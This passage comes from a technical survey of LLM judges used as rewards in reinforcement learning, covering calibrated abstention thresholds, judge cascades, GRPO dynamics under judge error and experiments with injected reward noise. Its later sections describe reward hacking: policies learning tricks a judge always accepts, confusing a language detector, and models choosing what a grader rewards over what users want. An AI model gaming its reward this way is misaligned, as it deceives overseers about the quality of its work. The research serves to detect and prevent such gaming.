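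$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \hat{\lambda}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Testing many thresholds usually requires a correction for multiple comparisons, but this procedure doesn't need one because of the order in which it tests them. It can select a threshold with too many errors only if it passes the strictest such threshold, and the chance of that is at most δ. This holds only if the team fixes the list of thresholds before looking at the labels. The first threshold on the list should also retain enough verdicts to be able to pass. With α and δ at 10%, a threshold that retains fewer than 22 verdicts fails even if all of them are correct.

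### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A cheap judge can pass its uncertain cases to a stronger one instead of abstaining immediately. Jung and colleagues calibrate the cheapest judge on the whole calibration set, remove the pairs on which it is confident enough, and calibrate the next judge on the remaining pairs. With three judges, each gets a third of the permitted risk δ. The error rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it stays below α if every judge's error rate is below α.

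They tested a cascade of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts with several human preferences for each pair. The target was 90% agreement with people, and they repeated the test with 1,000 random splits into calibration and test data:

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo without abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, keeping verdicts with at least 90% confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
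| GPT-4-turbo, observed error rate below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Without the upper bound, a threshold that looked good on the calibration set missed the target about half the time on new data. On Chatbot Arena, a set of comparisons by chatbot users, the cascade met an 85% target in 91.0% of runs with 63.2% coverage. GPT-4-turbo gave only 17.5% of the verdicts.

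The judges tended to abstain on questions that people disagreed about more. On average, 90.2% of people chose the majority answer for the pairs that the cascade judged, compared with 81.5% for the rest. Dropping the pairs where it abstained removes some dubious gold labels, but also makes matters of taste more likely to go without a reward.

A cascade helps only if the stronger judge is right on the items that are difficult for the weaker one. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a paper on abstention when data change, cites a finding that cheap decision models and language-model judges tend to err on the same items. Shared errors limit the gain from a cascade, just as they limit the gain from a panel of judges.

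### Newer versions

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) object in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that, contrary to the procedure's assumption, higher confidence doesn't always mean fewer errors. They train a small neural network to produce a better confidence score. Its inputs are the judge's answer probabilities when given each possible subset of each simulated annotator's examples. They penalise the network unless it ranks right verdicts above wrong ones by a margin, which adjusts during training.

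Five annotators with five examples each give 155 such subsets, so the judge needs 155 prompts per pair, compared with five for Simulated Annotators. The network also needs about 3,000 extra examples per dataset.

Jin and colleagues tested both methods with newer judges and an 85% target. The table shows the share of runs that met the target, first for a cascade starting with Llama 3 8B and then for one starting with Mistral-7B. Both cascades end with GPT-OSS-120B.

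| Dataset | Simulated Annotators | Learned confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% / 72.8% | 94.8% / 82.1% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and safety) | 46.9% / 37.0% | 51.6% / 42.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% / 74.0% | 92.7% / 77.9% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% / 59.0% | 79.2% / 64.3% |

The learned confidence helped in all eight tests, with equal or slightly higher coverage. But with δ at 10%, at least 90% of runs should meet the target, and even the new method achieved this in only two tests.

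Poorly ordered confidence scores can't fully explain these failures. They make the procedure stop too early, which reduces coverage, but the proof holds for any ordering. Noise in the test data probably explains some of the failures, because a run counts as successful only if agreement on the test sample reaches 85%. But on HH-RLHF, with answer probability as the confidence measure, none of the 1,000 runs succeeded at 58.6% coverage, and noise can't explain that. Those runs probably didn't meet the theorem's conditions. A team that uses this method should test its chosen threshold on fresh labels rather than rely on the proof.

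*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives an uncertain judge more evidence instead of passing the case to a stronger judge. The judge first decides without search results whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its confidence is below one threshold, it gets three web search results and decides again. If its confidence is still below a second threshold, it abstains. The team calibrates both thresholds jointly, using the same binomial bound.

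The researchers tested this on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, using half for calibration. These are the coverages with Qwen3-8B as the judge and also as the model that answered the questions, with at most 20% errors permitted:

| Dataset | Memory only | With search |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% |

Coverage depended on new evidence. When the judge reconsidered its verdict without any, coverage on HotpotQA was only 7%. The average error rate stayed within the limit in every configuration the researchers tested, and also when they repeated the searches for two of the datasets three months later, although many search results had changed.

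However, a 20% limit is generous for a reward. With a 5% limit, coverage was 12% on TriviaQA and almost zero on the other three datasets. The gold labels also came from a small language model that compared the answers with references, so that model's mistakes affect the measured error rates.

The guarantee also has a gap, because the bound holds only for a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, while Badshah and colleagues search through many pairs for the one with the highest coverage. They also report a strict correction for this search, which reduces coverage from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. The correction is very conservative, because neighbouring thresholds keep almost the same verdicts. It would be simpler to calibrate on one half of the labels and check the chosen pair on the other.

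Guarantees for more complex verdicts are less developed. *SCOPE* (2026), an earlier method by the same researchers, covers choices between two answers and leaves rubric-based scoring to future work. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) addresses choices among more than two candidates. A guarantee on each criterion doesn't extend to the whole rubric. If each of ten verdicts has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 35% of the time.

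### An average can hide a bad domain

These guarantees all apply to the average error rate on data like the calibration set. Suppose 80% of the retained verdicts are about code, with 3% errors, and 20% are about fiction, with 35% errors. The average is 9.4%, which meets a 10% limit even though the judge is unreliable on fiction. If training uses equal amounts of code and fiction, the average rises to 19%.

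Salem, Pontes and colleagues observed this problem in models that answer multiple-choice questions and abstain when unsure (*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, 2026). After a moderate change in the mix of question groups, models using a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials.

A limit on the error rate also fails to detect a judge that accepts everything. The rubber stamp in the introduction's poetry example would meet a 90% target without abstaining. For yes-or-no verdicts, a team should apply the binomial bound separately to the retained good outputs and the retained bad ones. The rubber stamp would then fail, because it is wrong about every bad poem. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem if the better answer is equally likely to come first or second.

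Another approach is to correct the judge's confidence in every domain. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses multicalibration, which requires a judge's confidence to match its accuracy within each identified group and at each level of confidence. If the judge is 80% confident about each poem in a set, it should judge 80% of them correctly, and the same applies to code. The method can correct only for groups that the team has identified, so a weakness confined to some other group, such as satirical poems, could remain.

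### Carrying calibration to another domain

A team would need many fewer labels if it could calibrate a judge in one domain and use the result in others. Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* with 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics, code, summaries and general knowledge. The judges stated the probability that an answer was correct, and the researchers fitted a formula that converts these probabilities into more accurate ones. For example, if answers with a stated probability of 90% are right only 70% of the time, the formula should turn 90% into about 70%.

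They compared two common formulas, where $s$ is the stated probability and $\sigma$ is the inverse of the logit function:

$$\text{temperature: } \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right) \qquad \text{Platt: } \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(s)+b\big)$$

Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, $T$, and makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. Platt scaling has two, $a$ and $b$, so it can also shift the probabilities up or down. The study covers 1,176 transfers from one domain to another. The table shows the main 448, which used eight small judges. A transfer counts as harmful if it increased the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one).

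| Formula | Labels used to fit it | Harmful transfers | ECE afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.393 |
| Temperature | 24 from the original domain | 13% | 0.281 |
| Temperature | All domains except the new one | 17% | 0.271 |
| Temperature | 16 from the new domain | 9% | 0.254 |
| Platt | 24 from the original domain | 34% | 0.371 |
| Platt | 16 from the new domain | 12% | 0.257 |

The abstract compares 34% for Platt scaling carried over from another domain with 9% for temperature scaling on 16 new labels, so both the formula and the labels differ. Temperature scaling gives 13% when carried over and 9% with the new labels, a difference within the margin of error. Platt scaling gives 34% and 12%. More flexible formulas therefore seem riskier to carry over, probably because they fit how often answers are correct in the original domain.

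Platt scaling fitted on another domain hurt better judges more. With four stronger open models, it was harmful in 55% of transfers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it made the probabilities worse on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain never made them worse.

Sixteen labels are still too few to produce trustworthy probabilities. An ECE of 0.25 is high, although test sets of only 24 answers inflate it. The gold labels came mostly from automatic rules, and two small models wrote all the answers, so the exact numbers may not apply to a modern policy.

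Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain without either labels from that domain or assumptions about how the domains are related. Suppose the judge gives every answer in the new domain the same score, and either 25% or 75% of those answers are correct. The unlabelled data look identical in both cases, so any method must give the same probability in both, and it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

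The difference in the share of correct answers between the two domains doesn't reliably predict whether a transfer will work either. Its correlation with the change in the Brier score after Platt scaling was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 for answers from the second model.

Both formulas preserve the order of the confidence scores (as long as $a$ is positive), so recalibration can't improve that order. If the judge is about as confident in its wrong verdicts about fiction as in its right ones, recalibration can reveal that it is unreliable there, but no confidence threshold will isolate a reliable subset.

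### A separate threshold for each domain

The obvious solution is to calibrate a threshold in each domain. To cover 20 domains at a total risk of 10%, the Bonferroni correction permits a risk of only 0.5% in each. This changes the earlier example, with its limit of 10% errors:

| | One threshold | Each of 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted risk (δ) | 10% | 0.5% |
| Fewest verdicts that can pass without errors | 22 | 51 |
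| Most errors allowed in 200 verdicts | 14 | 9 |
| Upper bound for 10 errors in 200 verdicts | 7.6% | 10.4% |

The threshold with 10 errors in 200 verdicts now narrowly fails. Those 200 are retained verdicts, so if the judge abstains half the time, the team needs 400 labels in each domain, or 8,000 labels for 20 domains.

Salem and colleagues organise their thresholds in a hierarchy, with one for all questions, one for each group and one for each level of difficulty within a group. Every threshold needs at least 30 labels and must pass the binomial test with the Bonferroni correction. If a question's most specific threshold is missing or too strict, the method tries the next broader one.

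On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the method eliminated violations of the error limit for two of the three models tested. It reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points compared with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, these two models either abstained on everything or still had some excess errors.

Without separate thresholds by difficulty, violations on ARC Challenge returned to about 11%, the same as with a single threshold. Dividing a judge's tasks only by subject may therefore be too coarse, because a threshold that works for school algebra could fail on olympiad problems.

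A training pipeline should probably not copy the fallback to broader thresholds. If the judge fails the test for fiction, a broader threshold that passed mostly because of the judge's results on code would still accept some of its fiction verdicts. Abstaining on the whole domain until that domain has its own threshold would be safer.

### When the policy changes

Even a separate threshold for each domain works only if outputs resemble the calibration set, and training changes the policy's outputs. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that calibration can fail even if the prompts stay the same, because a new policy may write in a style that the judge overrates.

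Jung and colleagues calibrated the cascade on answers from one set of chatbots and tested it on answers from another. It met its targets in more than 90% of runs, although coverage at a 90% target was only 31.8%. This is encouraging, but nobody had trained the new chatbots to get favorable verdicts from the judge. Abstention removes the reward for the judge's uncertain mistakes, which leaves the policy only the confident ones to exploit.

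To correct for the change, *Range-GRPO* (2026) gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the policy's current outputs. This can work only if the calibration set contains such examples. When Afrin and Shihab tried reweighting between domains, a simple classifier could usually tell the two domains' texts apart perfectly, and the reweighting didn't help. A new trick that the policy learns during training would likewise be missing from the older calibration data.

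A more direct solution is to label a few new outputs at intervals during training. *Causal Judge Evaluation* tests whether the average difference between gold labels and calibrated predictions is zero for each new policy. With 100 new labels and a judge that should be right 90% of the time, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the test would probably detect a fall to 80%. The test could miss errors that cancel out, such as too much confidence in long answers and too little in short ones.

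In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured a judge's calibration throughout a training run. Their judge is a language model with an extra component that turns its internal state into a probability for each possible verdict. They average these probabilities over both orders of the options and correct them with Platt scaling, fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. The reward is the resulting probability that an answer is correct, so a doubtful answer gets a middling reward and the judge never has to abstain.

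The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained on mathematics problems for 100 steps with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Across 25,600 of the policy's answers, the judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model and the same correction but took its confidence from ordinary answer probabilities.

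On a separate set of 1,758 problems that the original policy usually failed, the judge was overconfident. Its average stated probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. GRPO would cancel out this error if the judge overrated every answer to a problem equally, but a fixed confidence threshold would still let through more wrong verdicts than intended.

The run was short, and Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge. They could measure its calibration on every answer because mathematics problems have known solutions. In fiction or medical advice, the same check would require new human labels throughout training.

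## What theory predicts when the judge makes mistakes

Even a carefully audited judge with a confidence threshold makes some mistakes, and the policy trains on them. For yes-or-no rewards, Rad and colleagues showed mathematically why the sign of J sets the direction of learning under GRPO. The assumptions in their analysis also show where a team shouldn't rely on J alone.

### From J to the direction of learning

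Take a single prompt, and suppose that a share $p$ of the policy's outputs to it is bad. The judge gives a reward of 1 to each output it accepts and 0 to the rest. Its overall acceptance rate is

$$q = (1-p)\,\text{TPR} + p\,\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} - Jp$$

The rewards have a mean of $q$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so in a large group the average advantages are

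$$\text{good: } \frac{\text{TPR}-q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma} \qquad \text{bad: } \frac{\text{FPR}-q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

The gap between the average advantages of good and bad outputs is $J/\sigma$. The medical judge in the introduction had a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.40. On a prompt where half the outputs are good, $q$ is 0.60 and $\sigma$ is about 0.49. Good outputs then get an average advantage of +0.41 and bad ones get −0.41, a gap of 0.82. With a perfect judge, the gap would be 2.

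This gap drives the change in the share of bad outputs during training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The factor $p(1-p)$ appears twice. It appears once because the algorithm learns by comparing good outputs with bad ones, and a group made up almost entirely of one kind offers few comparisons. It appears again because a language model computes probabilities from internal scores, and a small change in a score moves a probability near 50% much more than one near 0% or 100%.

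Only J can be negative, so its sign determines whether the share of bad outputs falls towards zero (positive J) or rises towards 100% (negative J). When J is zero, the share has no systematic trend, but the policy still changes at random because each group is a small random sample of its outputs. All three behaviours appeared in experiments with artificial errors, which the next section describes.

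With a perfect judge, learning is fastest when half the outputs are bad and about 12 times slower when 95% are. If every output is bad, the policy learns nothing, since it has no good outputs to reinforce.

As long as J is positive, the judge's mistakes change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues sum up as "rate, not fate". They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. This is right for a prompt where half the outputs are bad, but the slowdown grows as the policy improves. With a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25, the equation implies that cutting the share of bad outputs from 50% to 10% takes 2.4 times as long as with a perfect judge, and cutting it from 50% to 1% takes almost five times as long.

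The type of mistake also affects training speed, through $\sigma$. For example, a strict judge and a lenient judge can both have a J of 0.3 on a prompt where 87% of outputs are bad. If the strict judge accepts 30% of good outputs and no bad ones, it produces a gap of 1.55. If the lenient judge accepts every good output and 70% of bad ones, it produces a gap of 0.68. Training should therefore be faster with the strict judge while most outputs are bad, and with the lenient judge once most are good.

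Rad and colleagues tested both judges on a model that initially solved about 13% of its problems, and the strict judge led to better results. They attribute this to how quickly mistakes disappear late in training, but their late-stage formulas favour the lenient judge. The early gap is a better explanation, although the large-group formula exaggerates it. With groups of eight, as in their experiment, the strict judge rejects everything in about 73% of groups, and those groups provide no training signal. At this group size, the ratio between the two gaps is about 1.25 rather than 2.3.

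### Assumptions behind the result

The most important assumption is that the judge's chance of making a mistake depends only on the output's quality. A false positive rate of 10% then means that every bad output has the same 10% chance of acceptance.

The basic equation also leaves out the KL penalty, which many pipelines use to discourage the model from moving away from its starting point. With this penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance. If J is positive, the final share of bad outputs lies between zero and its starting value. When the penalty is strong, the improvement is proportional to $J/\sigma$, so halving J at the same $\sigma$ halves the improvement, however long the run lasts. Judge errors then affect the final result as well as the speed of training, so "rate, not fate" no longer holds. Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion from the studies in their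 survey, and add that random errors also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

The basic equation treats all good outputs as one kind. Rad and colleagues also analyse a version with several kinds, in which whichever kind is already most common crowds out the others, even if the judge rewards them all equally. A policy trained on fiction with a perfect judge could still end up writing only one kind of good story.

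### Reliable and unreliable domains in one run

Most training runs mix prompts from many domains. GRPO normalises the advantages in every group to a standard deviation of 1, unless all the rewards are equal. It does this even when the judge can't recognise a good output.

The table applies this to the judge from the introduction, for prompts where half the outputs are good. The last column shows the share of the variance in the advantages that comes from real differences in quality. This share equals $\rho^2$, which determined how many human labels the judge's scores could save.

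| Domain | J | Acceptance rate | Advantage gap | Variance due to quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code explanation | 0.85 | 52.5% | 1.70 | 72% |
| Medical advice | 0.40 | 60% | 0.82 | 17% |
| Poetry | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0% |

The rest of the variance is noise, and in poetry all of the variance is noise. Suppose the judge accepts seven of eight poems. The rejected poem gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. In code explanation, a group with four acceptances and four rejections has advantages of only +1 and −1. The largest advantage in the batch, in magnitude, may therefore come from an arbitrary verdict on a poem.

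If the judge's mistakes are random, the pushes they give the model cancel out over a long run, but they make the run less efficient. Suppose a third of the groups with unequal rewards come from poetry, and every group adds the same amount of noise. The run then needs 2.25 times as many groups to reach the same signal-to-noise ratio as a run without poetry, and gating removes the need for those extra groups.

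Reweighting helps only if the team does it after normalisation. Multiplying every poetry reward by 0.1 has practically no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Multiplying the poetry advantages by 0.1 does shrink the noise. (Formulas that correct rewards for known error rates, which a later section covers, can't rescue a domain where J is zero, because there is no signal to recover.)

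Without dividing by $\sigma$, the gap between good and bad outputs is $J$ instead of $J/\sigma$, and a domain's influence depends on how much its rewards vary. The poetry judge would lose influence because it accepts almost everything. But a judge that accepted half of all poems at random would produce rewards with the largest possible variance, so gating is still needed.

### Scores that barely differ

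For judges that give graded scores, accuracy usually means the share of pairs ranked correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a judge can rank every pair correctly and still train the policy arbitrarily slowly. This happens when reward variance is too low, meaning that the judge gives very similar scores to the outputs the policy is likely to write.

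Their theorem covers training that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If $V$ is the reward variance for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, the time needed to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold. Razin and colleagues also constructed a judge that is almost completely inaccurate but still trains a model quickly, because it scores one good output far above all others.

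To test the theory, researchers trained the small model Pythia-2.8B with six judges, using the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold labels. They first put all the judges on the same scale. Five judges ranked 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly and had reward variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The sixth ranked every pair as ArmoRM did, but the researchers had squeezed its scores together until their variance was 0.11. It improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate judges did.

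After one pass through the training prompts, improvement in the gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The best predictor, at 0.94, was an average of variance and accuracy on both the policy's outputs and other models' outputs. With only six judges, one of them an artificial extreme, the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. In longer runs with the less accurate judges, the gold score levelled off sooner and could even fall. A publicly available judge, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance with every policy tested and produced the largest gains in its own score, but these gains didn't lead to higher gold scores.

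GRPO's division cancels any uniform squeezing of the scores, although Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also apply to GRPO. The division can't restore differences that the judge has rounded into ties. If the differences between scores are smaller than the judge's random variation between calls, GRPO magnifies that variation, so the rescoring test described earlier should cover several outputs for the same prompt.

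The spread also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues proved that which of two judges is better for training can depend on the starting policy. A judge that clearly separates a weak model's answers may give nearly equal scores to a strong model's answers, so the team has to measure the spread again when it changes the policy.

### Strong selection

A judge that gives scores has many possible cut-offs, each with its own TPR and FPR. The ROC curve plots these pairs, and J is the curve's height above the diagonal at one cut-off. J doesn't determine what happens under strong selection, such as generating hundreds of outputs and keeping only the one with the highest score. There, the ratio of TPR to FPR matters more:

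$$\text{share of accepted outputs that are good} = \frac{(1-p)\,\text{TPR}}{(1-p)\,\text{TPR} + p\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose 10% of the policy's outputs are good. A judge with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.40 has the same J as one with a TPR of 0.42 and an FPR of 0.02. But only 18% of the outputs that the lenient judge accepts are good, compared with 70% for the strict one.

*ROC-n-reroll* (2025), another theoretical paper led by Dorner, analyses how the ROC curve determines the trade-off between accuracy and computing power when a team selects outputs this way. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the part of the curve near zero false positives limits the accuracy that selection can reach, and measurements made with little computing power can't predict that limit. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that the outcome also depends on which outputs the model can generate.

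This part of the curve is very hard to measure. For 99% of accepted outputs to be good when only 10% of all outputs are, a judge with a TPR of 0.50 needs an FPR below 0.06%. Showing that with 95% confidence would require testing the judge on more than 5,000 bad outputs without a single wrong acceptance, far more than the 50 or 100 in the audits discussed earlier.

Rad and colleagues' analysis has no such cap because it assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, so any positive J eventually eliminates the bad outputs. If the medical judge filters the same outputs ten times and its mistakes are independent each time, every round doubles the odds that a remaining output is good, because 0.80 / 0.40 = 2. Ten rounds then raise the share of good outputs from 10% to 99%. If the judge always repeats its verdict on the same output, the first round raises the share to 18% and the other nine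 change nothing.

Real judges are closer to the second case, according to the tests of repeated calls. The policy writes new outputs throughout training, so a mistake about one output may not matter much. But if the judge overrates a feature that the policy can reproduce, the policy will keep earning rewards for it.

### Mistakes that the policy can learn to trigger

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, for outputs of a given quality, it doesn't depend on the prompt or the output. They call it systematic if it depends on some property of the output, such as its format or a keyword. Only systematic errors can be exploitable, and only if the policy produces that property often enough for training to reinforce it. They conclude that exploitability affects the outcome of training more than the error rate does.

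A small extension of the theory shows why. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of good outputs and 10% of ordinary bad ones, but always accepts a bad output that contains a certain trick. At first, half the outputs are good and 0.5% use the trick. Each kind's share of the outputs then grows if its acceptance rate is above average and shrinks if it is below, in proportion to the gap. Biologists call this the replicator equation, and Rad and colleagues derive it for GRPO with a KL penalty on each update. Time is in arbitrary units.

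| Time | Good | Ordinary bad | Trick | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 6.5 | 95.5% | 1% | 3.5% | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 23 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| 35 | 8% | 0% | 92% | 0.98 | −0.20 |

The policy improves until J reaches zero and then gets worse, while the average reward rises throughout. The judge never changes, but its J falls because the trick makes up a growing share of the bad outputs. In the version of the equation without the KL penalty, rare outputs grow more slowly at first, so the decline would come later.

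An initial audit would probably miss this. It would measure a respectable J of 0.69, and a sample of 50 bad outputs would have about a 60% chance of containing no example of the trick. The equation for $p$ still gives the correct direction at each moment if the team uses the current J. But it doesn't describe how TPR and FPR change as the policy learns, so a J measured before training can't guarantee the outcome.

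### Habits that spread across domains

The same mathematics applies to traits that have nothing to do with quality. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that changes in such traits follow the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, this equation ties the change in a trait's average to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success. With the advantage $A$ in place of reproductive success, the change in the average of trait $z$ after a small update is roughly

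$$\Delta \bar{z} \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}(A, z)$$

Suppose half the poems in a run rhyme, and rhyming poems are no better or worse than the others. The judge accepts 95% of rhyming poems and 85% of the rest. Its TPR and FPR are both 0.90, so J is zero and Rad and colleagues' equation predicts no change in quality. But the average advantage of rhyming poems exceeds that of the others by 0.10/0.30 = 0.33, which is 40% of the gap between good and bad answers in medicine. The policy would steadily learn to rhyme. A domain with a J of zero can therefore still change the policy's behaviour, which is a stronger reason to gate it than the wasted training.

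In tests on language models trained with GRPO, Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from the Price equation closely tracked how traits changed. A team could use the covariance as a warning sign by measuring traits such as length, confidence or flattery in each group of outputs and checking whether outputs with more of a trait receive higher advantages. This requires no gold labels, but the team still has to decide which traits to measure.

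Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and co-authors from several AI companies and safety organisations, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework describes quantitatively which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore when training should favour reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to get reward, over behaviour that earns high reward without such reasoning. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

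In a training run with 20 equally common domains, a trick that works only in poetry earns extra reward in one group out of 20, while a confident tone that raises the judge's scores in every domain earns it in all of them. A reliability map should therefore record which biases recur across domains, because a bias that looks tolerable in each domain could have a large combined effect.

The evidence that training produces general reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of training and used synthetic documents to teach them that their grader rewarded one behavior while another authority, such as their users, wanted a different one. Later versions chose the behavior the grader rewarded more often. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before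 and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

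## Experiments that add known errors to the reward

To study how policies respond to a faulty reward, researchers take a task that a program can check reliably, add controlled errors to the program's verdicts, and train a policy on the altered verdicts. They hide the original verdicts from the policy and use them to compare its reward with its true accuracy throughout training.

### Random errors

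Rad and colleagues tested their theory this way on Python problems. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO for 1,410 steps, using groups of eight outputs and no KL penalty, and flipped each verdict independently at fixed rates. The table shows the share of 594 validation problems that the policy solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs:

| J | TPR | FPR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
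| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.16% |

Results improve as J increases, and accuracy falls only when J is negative. The two judges with a J of 0.3 are the strict and lenient ones compared earlier, and between these two, false positives do more harm than false negatives. The runs were too short to show whether noisy rewards would eventually lead to the same accuracy as clean ones, as the theory predicts.

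The collapse at −0.1 is much worse than the theory implies. The formula gives an advantage gap of about −0.2, compared with at least 2 for a perfect judge, so the policy should get worse at most a tenth as fast as it improves with clean rewards. Instead, it lost nearly all its ability in the time clean rewards took to add eight points. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer answers, which get no reward if they exceed the length limit, even when they are right. This would lower J further.

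Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for whole questions, so that every right answer to a flipped question earned 0 and every wrong answer earned 1. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Training failed at 50%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to zero with only 30% of questions flipped, even though J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to Llama's weaker reasoning ability before reinforcement learning.

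Another run in the same paper suggests that most of the Qwen improvement didn't depend on correct rewards, which would make the result weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. In that run, the reward counted phrases such as "we know that" and ignored the answer. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined because the policy kept rechecking its work until it ran out of space. The run with clean rewards scored only 5.6 points above that peak, and the run with 40% flips scored 1.8 points above it.

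Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single outputs to do little harm. Plesner and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarise. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run, while flipping 10% of single outputs lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

The way GRPO computes advantages may explain this. If all eight outputs in a group are right, flipping the whole group's rewards leaves them equal, so every advantage is zero. Flipping each reward with a probability of 10% leaves them equal only 43% of the time. In the other 57% of cases, GRPO pushes the policy away from some right answers and towards others, even though all eight are equally right.

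### Errors that follow a pattern

Real judges' mistakes usually have a pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with patterned ones on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, adding one kind of error at a time. The table shows true accuracy on 500 new sums:

| Error in the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
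|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

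When errors are random, false negatives hurt OLMo more than false positives do, the reverse of Rad and colleagues' result. This fits the theory, in which a lenient judge is better once most outputs are good. For Qwen, false positives do slightly more harm. So random false positives aren't always more harmful than random false negatives.

Patterned false negatives did little harm when the policy could avoid them, which it did by no longer using the formula marker. Egashira and colleagues also tried a judge that rejected every answer in English, which at first meant almost every answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the sums. If a judge rejects everything in a domain, the policy can't avoid the rejections and learns nothing there.

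Patterned false positives were much more harmful. When the judge accepted answers within a fixed margin of the right one, almost every output earned a reward by about step 50. Rewards within a group were then equal, and learning stalled. Halving the accepted range so that it lay only above or only below the right answer made results worse, particularly for OLMo, even though this judge made fewer mistakes at the start. One-sided errors probably push the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

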